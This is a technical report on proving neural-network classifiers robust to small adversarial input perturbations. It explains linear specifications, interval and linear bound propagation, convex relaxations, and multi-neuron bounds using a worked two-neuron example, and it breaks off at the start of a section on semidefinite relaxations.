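# Verifying neural networks against adversarial perturbations: linear specifications, relaxation methods and their limits

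## The verification problem and its standard form

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. The network is usually an image classifier, and the question is whether changing each pixel of a correctly labeled photograph by a small amount can change the label. Even a tiny picture has too many such variants to test them all. A verifier is a program that instead analyzes the network's weights. It either proves that no variant changes the label, finds one that does, or stops without an answer.

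### Networks and adversarial examples

Most of this work concerns feedforward networks with ReLU activations. These networks consist of a fixed sequence of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to each entry. One entry of a hidden layer, together with its ReLU, is a neuron. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into flat-sided regions and the output within each region is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Convolutions are also linear, as is batch normalisation after training, so networks that combine them with ReLUs are piecewise linear too. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that most networks then in use were piecewise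 linear.

A classifier for K classes computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking exp(yⱼ) for each logit yⱼ and dividing by the sum of all K exponentials. The exponential is increasing and the divisor is the same for every class, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. Any question about which label the classifier predicts can therefore be answered from the logits, without computing the softmax.

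Concern about small changes to a network's input dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Finding this change exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. They succeeded for every network and every sample they tried, and named the results adversarial examples. In their best-known figure, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labels each altered photograph an ostrich. The figure shows the alterations magnified tenfold to make them visible.

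Their comparison with random noise matters more for verification. On images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (pixels run from 0 to 1) left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The adversarial inputs lie in small regions that random sampling rarely hits, so correct classification of thousands of random variants is weak evidence of robustness. The definition of an adversarial example has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes one as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real input, that gets a wrong output.

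### What counts as a small change

A proof needs an exact set of inputs to range over, called the perturbation set. The common choice is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any single coordinate. Around an example x⁰, with radius δ, it is

S = { x : |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ δ for every coordinate i }.

This set is a box. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, independently of the others. Other norms give other shapes; the ℓ₂ norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, gives a round ball.

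Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the ℓ∞ ball to approximate visual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future work. The approximation is crude, since the ball excludes a one-pixel shift of the whole picture but includes a faint speckle over all of it. The ball is mathematically convenient because two linear inequalities per coordinate describe it exactly (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*), and restricting it to valid pixel values leaves a box.

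### The specification

A specification is the property to prove. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write it in a general form:

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x in S, where y = f(x) is the network's output.

F can be any real-valued function of input and output, and a positive value marks a violation. Most earlier work, they observe, had assumed something much narrower, the linear specification

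cᵀy + d ≤ 0 for every x in S.

Here c is a fixed list of weights, one per output, and d is a fixed number.

Local robustness, the property that the predicted class stays the same throughout S, fits this form. Let t be the correct class and i a rival. Put +1 in position i of c, −1 in position t, zeros elsewhere, and set d = 0. Then cᵀy + d equals yᵢ − yₜ, and the inequality keeps the rival's logit from overtaking the correct one. The same quantity with its sign reversed, yₜ − yᵢ, is the margin over class i. With K classes there are K − 1 rivals, so local robustness is K − 1 linear specifications that must all hold: nine for a digit classifier, 999 for a classifier with a thousand labels. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which the inequality as written allows. Most authors rule it out by demanding a strictly positive margin.)

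Equivalently, the smallest margin over all inputs in S and all rivals must be above zero, which is how Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) state the condition in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. A lower bound above zero is enough to prove this, so the exact minimum isn't needed. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses this rule, certifying an example only when the lower bound on every margin is positive.

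Refuting local robustness takes only one input for which one rival class beats the correct class. Many tools therefore search for a counterexample and count the property as proved when they can show that none exists. The rules of the annual competition for verifiers follow the same approach. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a specification file there describes the failure: an input inside the box for which class 1 beats the correct class, or class 2 does, and so on through the rivals. So the answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that the property holds. The files are simple. For example, in a file in the older format shown in *VNN-LIB 2.0* by Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), the query consists of bounds on each input and one line comparing two outputs.

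### A network small enough to check by hand

Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The hidden layer has two neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the two logits are y₁ = 2.5 and y₂ = h₁ + h₂. At the centre the logits are 2.5 and 0, so class 1 wins. The hidden layer is a stock teaching example, which *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) also works through; the constant logit turns it into a classifier.

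There is one rival, so local robustness is the single inequality y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. It holds if h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2.5. Each neuron is either on (positive input) or off, which leaves four cases:

- Both on: the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, at most 2.
- Only h₁ on: the sum is x₁ + x₂, at most 2.
- Only h₂ on: the sum is x₁ − x₂, at most 2.
- Both off: the sum is 0.

The largest value of y₂ is therefore 2, which the network reaches everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1. The smallest margin is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the network is locally robust.

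The proof depends on the joint bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. Each neuron can reach 2 by itself, h₁ at (1, 1) and h₂ at (1, −1), but along the edge between these points one decreases by as much as the other increases. A method can easily miss this bound. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (2021) reports the same relation, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, for a small example network whose outputs each range from 0 to 2, and states that its own type of polyhedron cannot represent it.

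Checking cases by hand does not scale, because n neurons that can each be on or off give up to 2ⁿ cases. Tjeng and colleagues studied a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. On average, about 121 of them were unstable, meaning the bounds allowed their input to be either negative or positive within the perturbation set.

### Attacks refute, verifiers prove

The cheap way to look for a violation is to climb towards one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from some point in S and computes how F changes as each input coordinate changes. It takes a step in the direction that raises F, moves the result back to the nearest point of S if it has left the set, and repeats:

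x ← Proj(x + η · dF/dx),

where η is the step size. For a box, the projection just clips each coordinate to its allowed range. Mądry and colleagues step by the sign of the gradient, applied to the training loss, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls the method the standard benchmark attack.

If the search reaches a point with F > 0, that point is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. A search that finds no such point shows very little, because a counterexample may still exist. On the small network, F is h₁ + h₂ − 2.5. At (0.2, 0.1) the gradient is (2, 0), so a search that starts there moves right to the edge x₁ = 1 and stops at F = −0.5. This is the true maximum, but nothing in the search shows that it is. At (−0.5, 0.1) both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so a search that starts there never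 moves. F is flat in this way over a quarter of the square. If the constant were 1.9 instead of 2.5, the network would have counterexamples near the right-hand edge, but a search that started in the flat quarter would still report none.

Random restarts help PGD find counterexamples. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with an exact method, which encodes each unstable ReLU with a 0/1 variable and solves the resulting mixed-integer program. For one digit classifier at radius 0.4, PGD found a misclassification for 39.22% of test images, while the exact method found one for 48.98%. PGD had therefore missed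 counterexamples for nearly 10% of the images. Attacks have improved since, but an attack's failure to find a counterexample still doesn't prove that none exists.

### Bounding the true answer from both sides

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" even when the property is true, usually because it reasons about a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains everything the network can do. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, as Tjeng and colleagues point out. Bunel and colleagues use "unsound" differently, for methods that can only refute a property, which this report calls attacks.

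Now run a sound verifier and an attack over the same test set. Let V be the examples that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, R the examples that really are correct and robust, and A the correctly classified examples that survive the attack. Soundness puts every member of V in R. No attack can find a counterexample where none exists, so every member of R is in A. Dividing the sizes of the three sets by the number of test examples gives

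verified share ≤ true share ≤ share surviving attack.

Papers report the left-hand quantity as certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the right-hand side, reporting accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what complete verification could certify.

| Classifier | Radius | Verified | True | Surviving attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (Tjeng and colleagues) | 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
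| Digits (Tjeng and colleagues) | 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| Digits (Tjeng and colleagues) | 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |
| Small photographs, built to be verifiable (Melis and colleagues) | 8/255 | 35.84% | unknown | 36.69% |
| Small photographs, trained only against attacks (Melis and colleagues) | 8/255 | about 0% | unknown | 41.99% |

In the digit rows, the verified share comes from an earlier incomplete verifier, and the true share comes from the exact solver. Both gaps widen as the radius grows.

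The two photograph classifiers have the same architecture and were tested with the same tools. For the one that Melis and colleagues trained with verification in mind, the upper and lower bounds on true robust accuracy are within 0.85 percentage points of each other. For the other, the bounds are roughly zero and 42%. The lower figure is extrapolated from the first ten images, on each of which the verifier failed within 1,000 seconds. The second network may well be more robust than the first, and it is more accurate on unaltered images, at 73.55% against 53.69%. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean either that the network is fragile or that the verifier cannot handle it.

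The inequality also assumes that the verifier and the attack examine the same function. Roy and colleagues note that verifiers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, although computers run it in finite-precision arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that theoretical soundness does not guarantee soundness for the deployed network. Rounding also caused problems in the competition, where earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. One tool's proof and another's counterexample could therefore in principle both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that meets the output condition only to within 10⁻⁴ incurs no penalty but can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

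### Why the linear form became standard

Linear specifications are standard partly because they cover many properties of interest. Classification reduces to comparing logits, and each comparison is a linear inequality. Bunel and colleagues encode any "and" or "or" of linear inequalities as a few additional layers that take maxima, so the verifier only has to check the sign of a single output. According to *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), every property studied up to then could be handled this way. Properties of the softmax probabilities, or of products of outputs, generally don't fit this form.

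*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) treats verification as an optimisation problem that minimises a linear function of the last hidden layer. The function's weights are the correct class's row of the final weight matrix minus the rival's row, so the specification is absorbed into the network's last layer. The constraints that define each layer from the one before are linear except for the ReLUs, which make the problem NP-hard. Without them it would be a linear program, which solvers handle routinely. Enclosing each ReLU's graph in a convex region makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is the global one. That minimum is at or below the true margin and is therefore a safe lower bound. A nonlinear objective could reintroduce local minima that are not global, even over a convex set, and would need its own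 relaxation.

A linear objective also has the same minimum over any closed and bounded set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. Replacing the network's reachable values with their exact hull would therefore leave the minimum unchanged. In the small network, the reachable pairs (h₁, h₂) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is already convex, and minimising 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ over it gives the true minimum of 0.5. Nobody can compute the hull for a network of realistic size, so a verifier has to use a larger shape. In the small network, any shape that contains the triangle and stays below the line h₁ + h₂ = 2.5 is still good enough for a proof.

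## Bounding the output with intervals and linear functions

A box is the simplest shape that contains every output a hidden layer can produce. It gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value. A verifier can compute a box for the first layer, use it to compute a box for the second, and finish with a lower bound on every margin. Carrying linear functions through the layers instead of single numbers takes more work but usually gives tighter bounds. Both procedures are forms of bound propagation. The small network's smallest margin is 0.5, but intervals give a lower bound of −1.5 and linear functions give −0.5, so neither procedure proves the network robust.

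### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs one rule for affine layers and one for activations. Suppose that h, the input to an affine layer z = Wh + b, lies in a box with midpoint μ and half-widths r. Then z lies in a box with

midpoint Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. To make one output as large as possible, push each input with a positive weight to the top of its range and each input with a negative weight to the bottom. Either way, that input adds its half-width times the absolute value of its weight. The activation rule is simpler. ReLU never decreases, so a neuron whose input lies in [l, u] has an output in [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Any other increasing activation works the same way. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put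 the cost of the whole computation at about two ordinary passes through the network.

In the small network, both inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1, so the neurons' inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ each lie in [−2, 2], and their outputs h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 2]. Then y₂ = h₁ + h₂ lies in [0, 4], and the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

Each individual neuron's range in this calculation is exact. The error comes from adding the two maxima, even though no input in the perturbation set attains both. A box bounds each neuron separately, so it can't represent the dependence between two neurons that share inputs.

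Gowal and colleagues remove one instance of this error without extra computation by merging the specification with the last affine layer before computing bounds. Suppose the logits are y₁ = h₁ + 1 and y₂ = h₁, with h₁ in [0, 2]. Bounding the logits separately gives [1, 3] and [0, 2], which allow the margin y₁ − y₂ to be as low as −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of exactly 1.

The errors in hidden layers remain and compound with depth. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, measured them on a random network with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. At radius 0.05, the true range of the first output was 1.81 to 1.85. Layer-by-layer intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47, which is useless for a proof. A linear relaxation followed the true set closely at that radius but became much looser at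 0.25. Intervals alone rarely prove much about an arbitrary network, although networks trained with interval bounds in mind behave very differently.

### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

A tighter relaxation keeps the link between a neuron's input and its output. If the input bounds l and u are both nonnegative, the ReLU is always on and h = z. If both are nonpositive, it is always off and h = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used three inequalities:

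h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Its upper side joins the two ends of the graph and lies furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u − l).

The gap depends on both the width of the range and how evenly it straddles zero. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with range [−2, 18] to one with range [−4, 4]. The first range is more than twice as wide, but its largest gap is smaller, at 1.8 compared with 2.

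Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns verification into a linear program:

- The variables are the inputs x and every neuron's z and h.
- Each input stays within δ of x⁰.
- Each affine layer contributes the equations z = Wh + b, with x in place of h for the first layer.
- Each stable neuron contributes h = z or h = 0, and each unstable neuron contributes its three inequalities.
- The objective is to minimise the margin over one rival.

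Every real run of the network satisfies these constraints, so the program's minimum is a safe lower bound on the margin.

In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line gives h ≤ z/2 + 1. One minimum of the program is at x = (1, 0), where both neurons have z = 1 and the triangles allow h = 1.5. The margin is then 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. In the real network, both neurons output 1 at that input, so the margin is 0.5.

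Ehlers also covered max-pooling, a common operation that outputs the largest of several values c₁, …, cₖ with lower bounds l₁, …, lₖ. The output d satisfies d ≥ cᵢ for every i. It also satisfies c₁ + … + cₖ ≥ d + (l₁ + … + lₖ) − maxᵢ lᵢ, because one of the values equals d and each of the others is at least its lower bound.

The program requires l and u as inputs. Ehlers computed initial bounds by interval arithmetic, then tightened them by minimising and maximising each neuron's value over the relaxation. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, so the process can be repeated. But each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron, and Wong and Kolter considered even one program per example and rival class intractable. Hardware is a further obstacle because, as Li and colleagues note, linear programming solvers mostly run on CPUs, while the fastest verifiers do the rest of their work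 on GPUs.

### Propagating linear functions backward

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoid the solver. Their method, CROWN, works back from the margin to the input, replacing each layer with linear functions. DeepPoly, which came from program analysis, uses nearly the same relaxation; the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) ranked it as the state of the art in linear approximation of ReLUs.

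To find a lower bound on a margin m(x):

1. Merge the specification with the last affine layer, which makes m a linear function of the last hidden layer, aᵀh + b.
2. Replace each hⱼ with a linear function of its own input zⱼ. For a stable neuron use zⱼ or 0, which is exact. For an unstable neuron with aⱼ < 0, use the upper line u(zⱼ − l)/(u − l). For one with aⱼ ≥ 0, use a lower line αzⱼ, with α anywhere from 0 to 1.
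3. Substitute z = Wh + b for the layer, with h now standing for the previous layer's outputs, and collect the coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input remains.

The sign rule is what makes the result sound. A negative coefficient turns an overestimate of hⱼ into an underestimate of the margin, and a positive coefficient preserves an underestimate. No replacement can raise the expression, so the result is a linear function with

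m(x) ≥ wᵀx + b₀ for every x in S.

Its minimum over the ℓ∞ ball has a closed form:

wᵀx⁰ + b₀ − δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

For a ball in another ℓₚ norm, the sum of absolute values becomes the ℓ_q norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the ℓ₂ ball, q is also 2. An upper bound can be computed the same way, with the two kinds of line exchanged.

In the small network m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. Both coefficients are negative, so both neurons get the upper line z/2 + 1:

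m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁.

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with interval bounds. The minimum over the box is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the same as the linear program's.

A failed bound also gives a candidate counterexample. The linear function is lowest when each input coordinate with a nonnegative coefficient is at the bottom of its range and each one with a negative coefficient is at the top. Li and colleagues run the real network at this point. Here the point is (1, −1) and the real margin is 0.5, so the candidate is spurious and the verifier still has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

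Step 2 uses the bounds l and u for every unstable neuron. CROWN computes them by treating each neuron's input as the network's output and running the same procedure, starting with the first layer. The bounds therefore depend on the radius in a complicated way, so Zhang and colleagues repeat the whole computation in a binary search to find the largest radius they can certify.

### Choosing the lower slope

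The line αz lies below the ReLU for every α between 0 and 1, so any slope in that range keeps the result sound, but a poor choice can make it much looser. Fast-Lin, an earlier algorithm that CROWN generalises, used the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l). Zhang and colleagues choose a slope of 1 if u ≥ |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

On a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons that classifies small colour photographs, the rule raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. Both radii are less than half of 1/255. Computation time per image rose from about 9 to 17 seconds.

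Minimising the area for each neuron separately needn't give the best bound on the output. Consider the lower bound on y₂ = h₁ + h₂ in the small network, whose true minimum is 0. The coefficients are now positive, so the lower lines apply. If both have slope α, then

y₂ ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

CROWN's rule sets α = 1, since u = |l|, and gives −2. Fast-Lin's slope of 1/2 gives −1, and a slope of 0 gives the exact answer, 0. Intervals also give 0, so a linear bound with badly chosen slopes can be looser than an interval bound. The best slope can also lie between 0 and 1. For ReLU(x) − x/2 with x in [−1, 1], a slope of 1/2 gives the true minimum of 0, while slopes of 0 and 1 both give −1/2.

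In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) optimise the slopes, α, with a method now called α-CROWN. They compute how the final bound changes with each slope, adjust the slopes to improve the bound, clip each one to [0, 1] and repeat. On a graphics processor, this was roughly 10 to 100 times faster than solving the linear program.

With l and u fixed, the best choice of α gives exactly the linear program's bound. But α-CROWN can do better, because the slopes also affect l and u for neurons in later layers. Suppose another layer followed the small network's hidden layer, and one of its neurons had input z₃ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5. With lower slopes of 1, the bounds on z₃ are −1.5 and 3.5, so the neuron counts as unstable. With slopes of 0, the lower bound is 0.5, so the neuron is always on and needs no relaxation. A linear program built from the first pair of bounds uses the upper line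 0.7z₃ + 1.05 for this neuron, which allows an output of 1.4 at z₃ = 0.5. This line stays fixed while the program is solved, because treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

The same paper plots this effect over one 200-step run. The linear program built from the initial bounds was much tighter than the unoptimised linear bound, but the optimised bound soon became tighter than that program. A new linear program built from the improved neuron bounds was slightly tighter still.

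Optimisation does not improve the bound on the small network's margin. Both coefficients are negative, so the calculation uses no lower line and there is no α to adjust.

### The dual view

Wong and Kolter derived almost the same computation from linear programming theory. Every linear program that minimises something has a dual, a companion maximisation program with the same optimal value. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints has a value at or below the original minimum, so it gives a valid lower bound on the margin.

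For the triangle relaxation, they showed that the dual has the form of a network that runs backward, much like the computation of gradients in training. In their sign convention, it starts with −1 at the margin. At an affine layer it multiplies by the transposed weights. At each ReLU it then applies one of three rules to the number v that arrives:

- If the neuron is always off, pass back 0.
- If it is always on, pass back v.
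- If it is unstable, pass back v·u/(u − l) when v is positive and αv when v is negative, for any α in [0, 1].

The dual's value is the margin at x⁰ computed from the resulting linear coefficients, minus a term for the perturbation and a term for each unstable neuron with positive v. The perturbation term is δ times the sum of the magnitudes of the values that reach the input. Each neuron's term is |l| times the value it passes back.

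In the small network, each neuron receives the value 1 and passes back 1/2. The values that reach the inputs are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The constant term is 2.5. The perturbation subtracts 1, and each of the two unstable neurons subtracts 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the total is 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. With exact ReLUs in place of the triangles, there would be no separate subtraction for the neurons.

Because every α in [0, 1] satisfies the dual's constraints, an optimiser can stop after any number of steps and still return a sound bound. A solver that stops early on the original program may return a point whose margin is above the minimum, and that margin is not a sound lower bound. Like Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter set every slope α to u/(u − l) rather than optimising it, and they obtained a bound from a single backward pass once l and u were known.

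### Where the small network's proof fails

Linear propagation evaluates its final bound only at actual inputs, so it never adds two maxima that can't occur together. Its bound on the small network is still a full unit too loose, because its bounding lines are chosen for a larger set of values than the network can reach.

Since the inputs lie in [−1, 1], the reachable pairs (z₁, z₂) fill only the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2 inside the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The sum of the two upper lines, (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2, equals h₁ + h₂ at all four corners of the square, but no input reaches those corners. Over the diamond, the smaller function (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 is a valid upper bound. It equals x₁ + 1, which never exceeds 2, so it gives the exact margin of 0.5.

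Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, distinguish two sources of error. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the reachable values of z in a simpler set, and functional loss comes from the choice of linear functions over that set. They show that α-CROWN, layer by layer, has no functional loss, because some choice of slopes gives the exact minimum of the layer's objective over its box. All of the small network's error is geometric, and fixing it requires treating the two neurons together or splitting the problem into cases.

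Geometric loss is worse for ℓ₂ perturbations because the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a standard digit image, which has 784 pixels, this factor is 28.

### What each bound costs

In a network with m layers of n neurons each, an ordinary forward pass multiplies a vector by an n × n matrix in each layer, which takes about mn² operations. Interval bounds take roughly twice as many. CROWN needs bounds on all n neurons of each layer, so it propagates an n × n matrix of coefficients backward instead of a single row, which takes about n³ operations per layer. Bounding layer k requires going back through k layers, so the total over all layers is the O(m²n³) that Zhang and colleagues report. With this method they certified networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute per image on one processor core.

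A common compromise uses intervals for the hidden neurons and a backward pass only for the margins.

| Method | Approximate work | Bound on the small network's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | mn² | −1.5 |
| Intervals for hidden neurons, linear functions for the margin | mn² per rival class | −0.5 |
| CROWN | m²n³ | −0.5 |
| α-CROWN | m²n³ for each optimisation step | −0.5 |
| Triangle linear program | one program with about 2mn variables per rival class, plus the cost of finding l and u | −0.5 |
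| True minimum | up to 2 to the power of the number of unstable neurons, by checking cases | 0.5 |

The compromise matches CROWN in the table only because intervals are exact in the first hidden layer. In deeper networks, loose intervals produce large triangles, which loosen the margin bound.

### Other activations, attention and general networks

Step 2 needs only one line above the activation and one below it, so the method also works for activations other than ReLU. Sigmoid and tanh curve upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. If a neuron's input range is entirely on one side of zero, Zhang and colleagues use a tangent for one bound and the line through the two endpoints for the other. If the range straddles zero, each bound is a line through one endpoint that is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero, and a binary search finds the point of contact. This added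 about 20% to the running time. Unlike ReLU, these functions are not linear on either side of zero, so even a neuron whose input is always positive adds some error.

Early implementations required a new derivation for each architecture. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated the derivation in a library, auto_LiRPA (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). The library represents a model as a graph of elementary operations and has a bounding rule for each. The backward procedure visits an operation only after everything that uses its output has passed back coefficients, and then adds those coefficients together. This handles residual connections, which feed a layer's output both to the next layer and to a later one. The library also has a forward mode, which computes linear bounds for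 every neuron in terms of the input.

Attention, the central operation in Transformer networks, needs rules for functions of more than one variable. It multiplies activations by other activations, so both factors can change with the input. If p ≥ lₚ and q ≥ l_q, then (p − lₚ)(q − l_q) is nonnegative, and expanding it gives a linear lower bound:

pq ≥ l_q·p + lₚ·q − lₚ·l_q.

A similar argument that uses one factor's upper bound gives a linear upper bound. These bounds can be loose. For example, with both factors in [−1, 1], the lower bound at p = q = 0 is −1, but the true product is 0. Attention also contains a softmax, which a verifier can break into exponentials, a sum and a division. The exponential curves upward, so a tangent bounds it from below and the line through its endpoints bounds it from above. The softmax's denominator is always positive, and the reciprocal also curves upward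 for positive inputs, so it can be bounded the same way.

Linear bounds also work for other perturbation sets, as long as a program can minimise a linear function over them. Xu and colleagues allowed an attacker to replace up to six words in a sentence with listed synonyms. The linear bound is then a sum with one term per word, and dynamic programming finds the replacements within the limit that minimise it.

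They tested this on a Transformer trained without a robustness objective to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. It was 82.0% accurate on unaltered sentences. With one replacement allowed, intervals certified 0.6% of the test sentences, forward linear bounds certified 60.6%, and a combination of forward and backward bounds certified 65.0%. With six replacements, the combined method certified 38.7%. On an LSTM, an older type of language network, no method certified more than 0.6%. So the bounds may not be useful on an architecture even if the methods support it.

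The range of supported operations has grown since. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) verified networks with the activations sine and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), as well as LSTMs and small vision Transformers. They computed the bounds with existing linear propagation and added new ways to split problems into cases.

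Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe this kind of linear propagation as the basis of state-of-the-art verification, but say it is limited by its fixed library of elementary operations. They study neural networks that control physical systems, whose equations of motion can combine several variables in one nonlinear function. To use the library, one has to split such a function into pieces and relax each piece separately. They instead enclose the whole function between two linear functions and insert the result into the graph as a single operation. An optimiser can adjust the slopes of these linear functions, as in α-CROWN.

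## Tighter relaxations and splitting into cases

The best lower bound on the small network's margin so far is −0.5, and the true minimum is 0.5. A verifier can close this gap by using a tighter convex set that treats the two neurons together, or by splitting the problem into cases in which each ReLU is linear. Either method proves the small network robust. Both require a lot of computation on large networks, so current verifiers combine versions of them that require less.

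### Bounding several neurons together

In the small network, the ReLU inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ always satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, and a ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input. So h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, and the margin is at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum. The triangle relaxation can't include this inequality because it constrains each neuron separately.

Multi-neuron relaxations generate such inequalities automatically. An early method, k-ReLU, encloses the joint behaviour of small groups of k neurons in a convex set. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates the convex hull of each group and allows any nonlinear activation. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks.

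A simple version appears in Shmuel and Katz (2026), *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*. For a group of d neurons, it uses inequalities of the form

ε₁(h₁ − s₁z₁) + … + ε_d(h_d − s_d z_d) ≤ t,

where each ε is −1, 0 or 1 and each s is the slope of that neuron's upper or lower line. To find t, the verifier bounds the left-hand side for each combination of neurons on and off, then keeps the largest bound. In the small network, take both ε equal to 1 and both slopes equal to 1/2. The left-hand side is then h₁ + h₂ − x₁, which takes these values:

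- x₁ when both neurons are on,
- x₂ when only h₁ is on,
- −x₂ when only h₂ is on,
- −x₁ when both are off.

None of these exceeds 1, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, which again gives the exact margin. The calculation goes through all four cases, but only once and only for this pair, and produces a single linear inequality.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the group, d. At least two of the ε must be nonzero, which leaves 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 choices. That is 4 for a pair, 20 for three neurons and 72 for four. Shmuel and Katz therefore used groups of two or three, and tested how many groups were worth bounding. They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and ran 344 robustness queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of nearly four hours per query. Marabou solved 202 queries with single-neuron bounds and 301 with joint bounds on one selected group at a time. It solved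 only 94 with joint bounds on nearly all unstable neurons, because computing the bounds took so long. This exhaustive version still did best on one network, which contained products and a softmax. It solved all 36 queries there, while the selective version solved 29.

### Semidefinite relaxations

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) starts from a different description of the ReLU. The equation h = max(z, 0) holds exactly when

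h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

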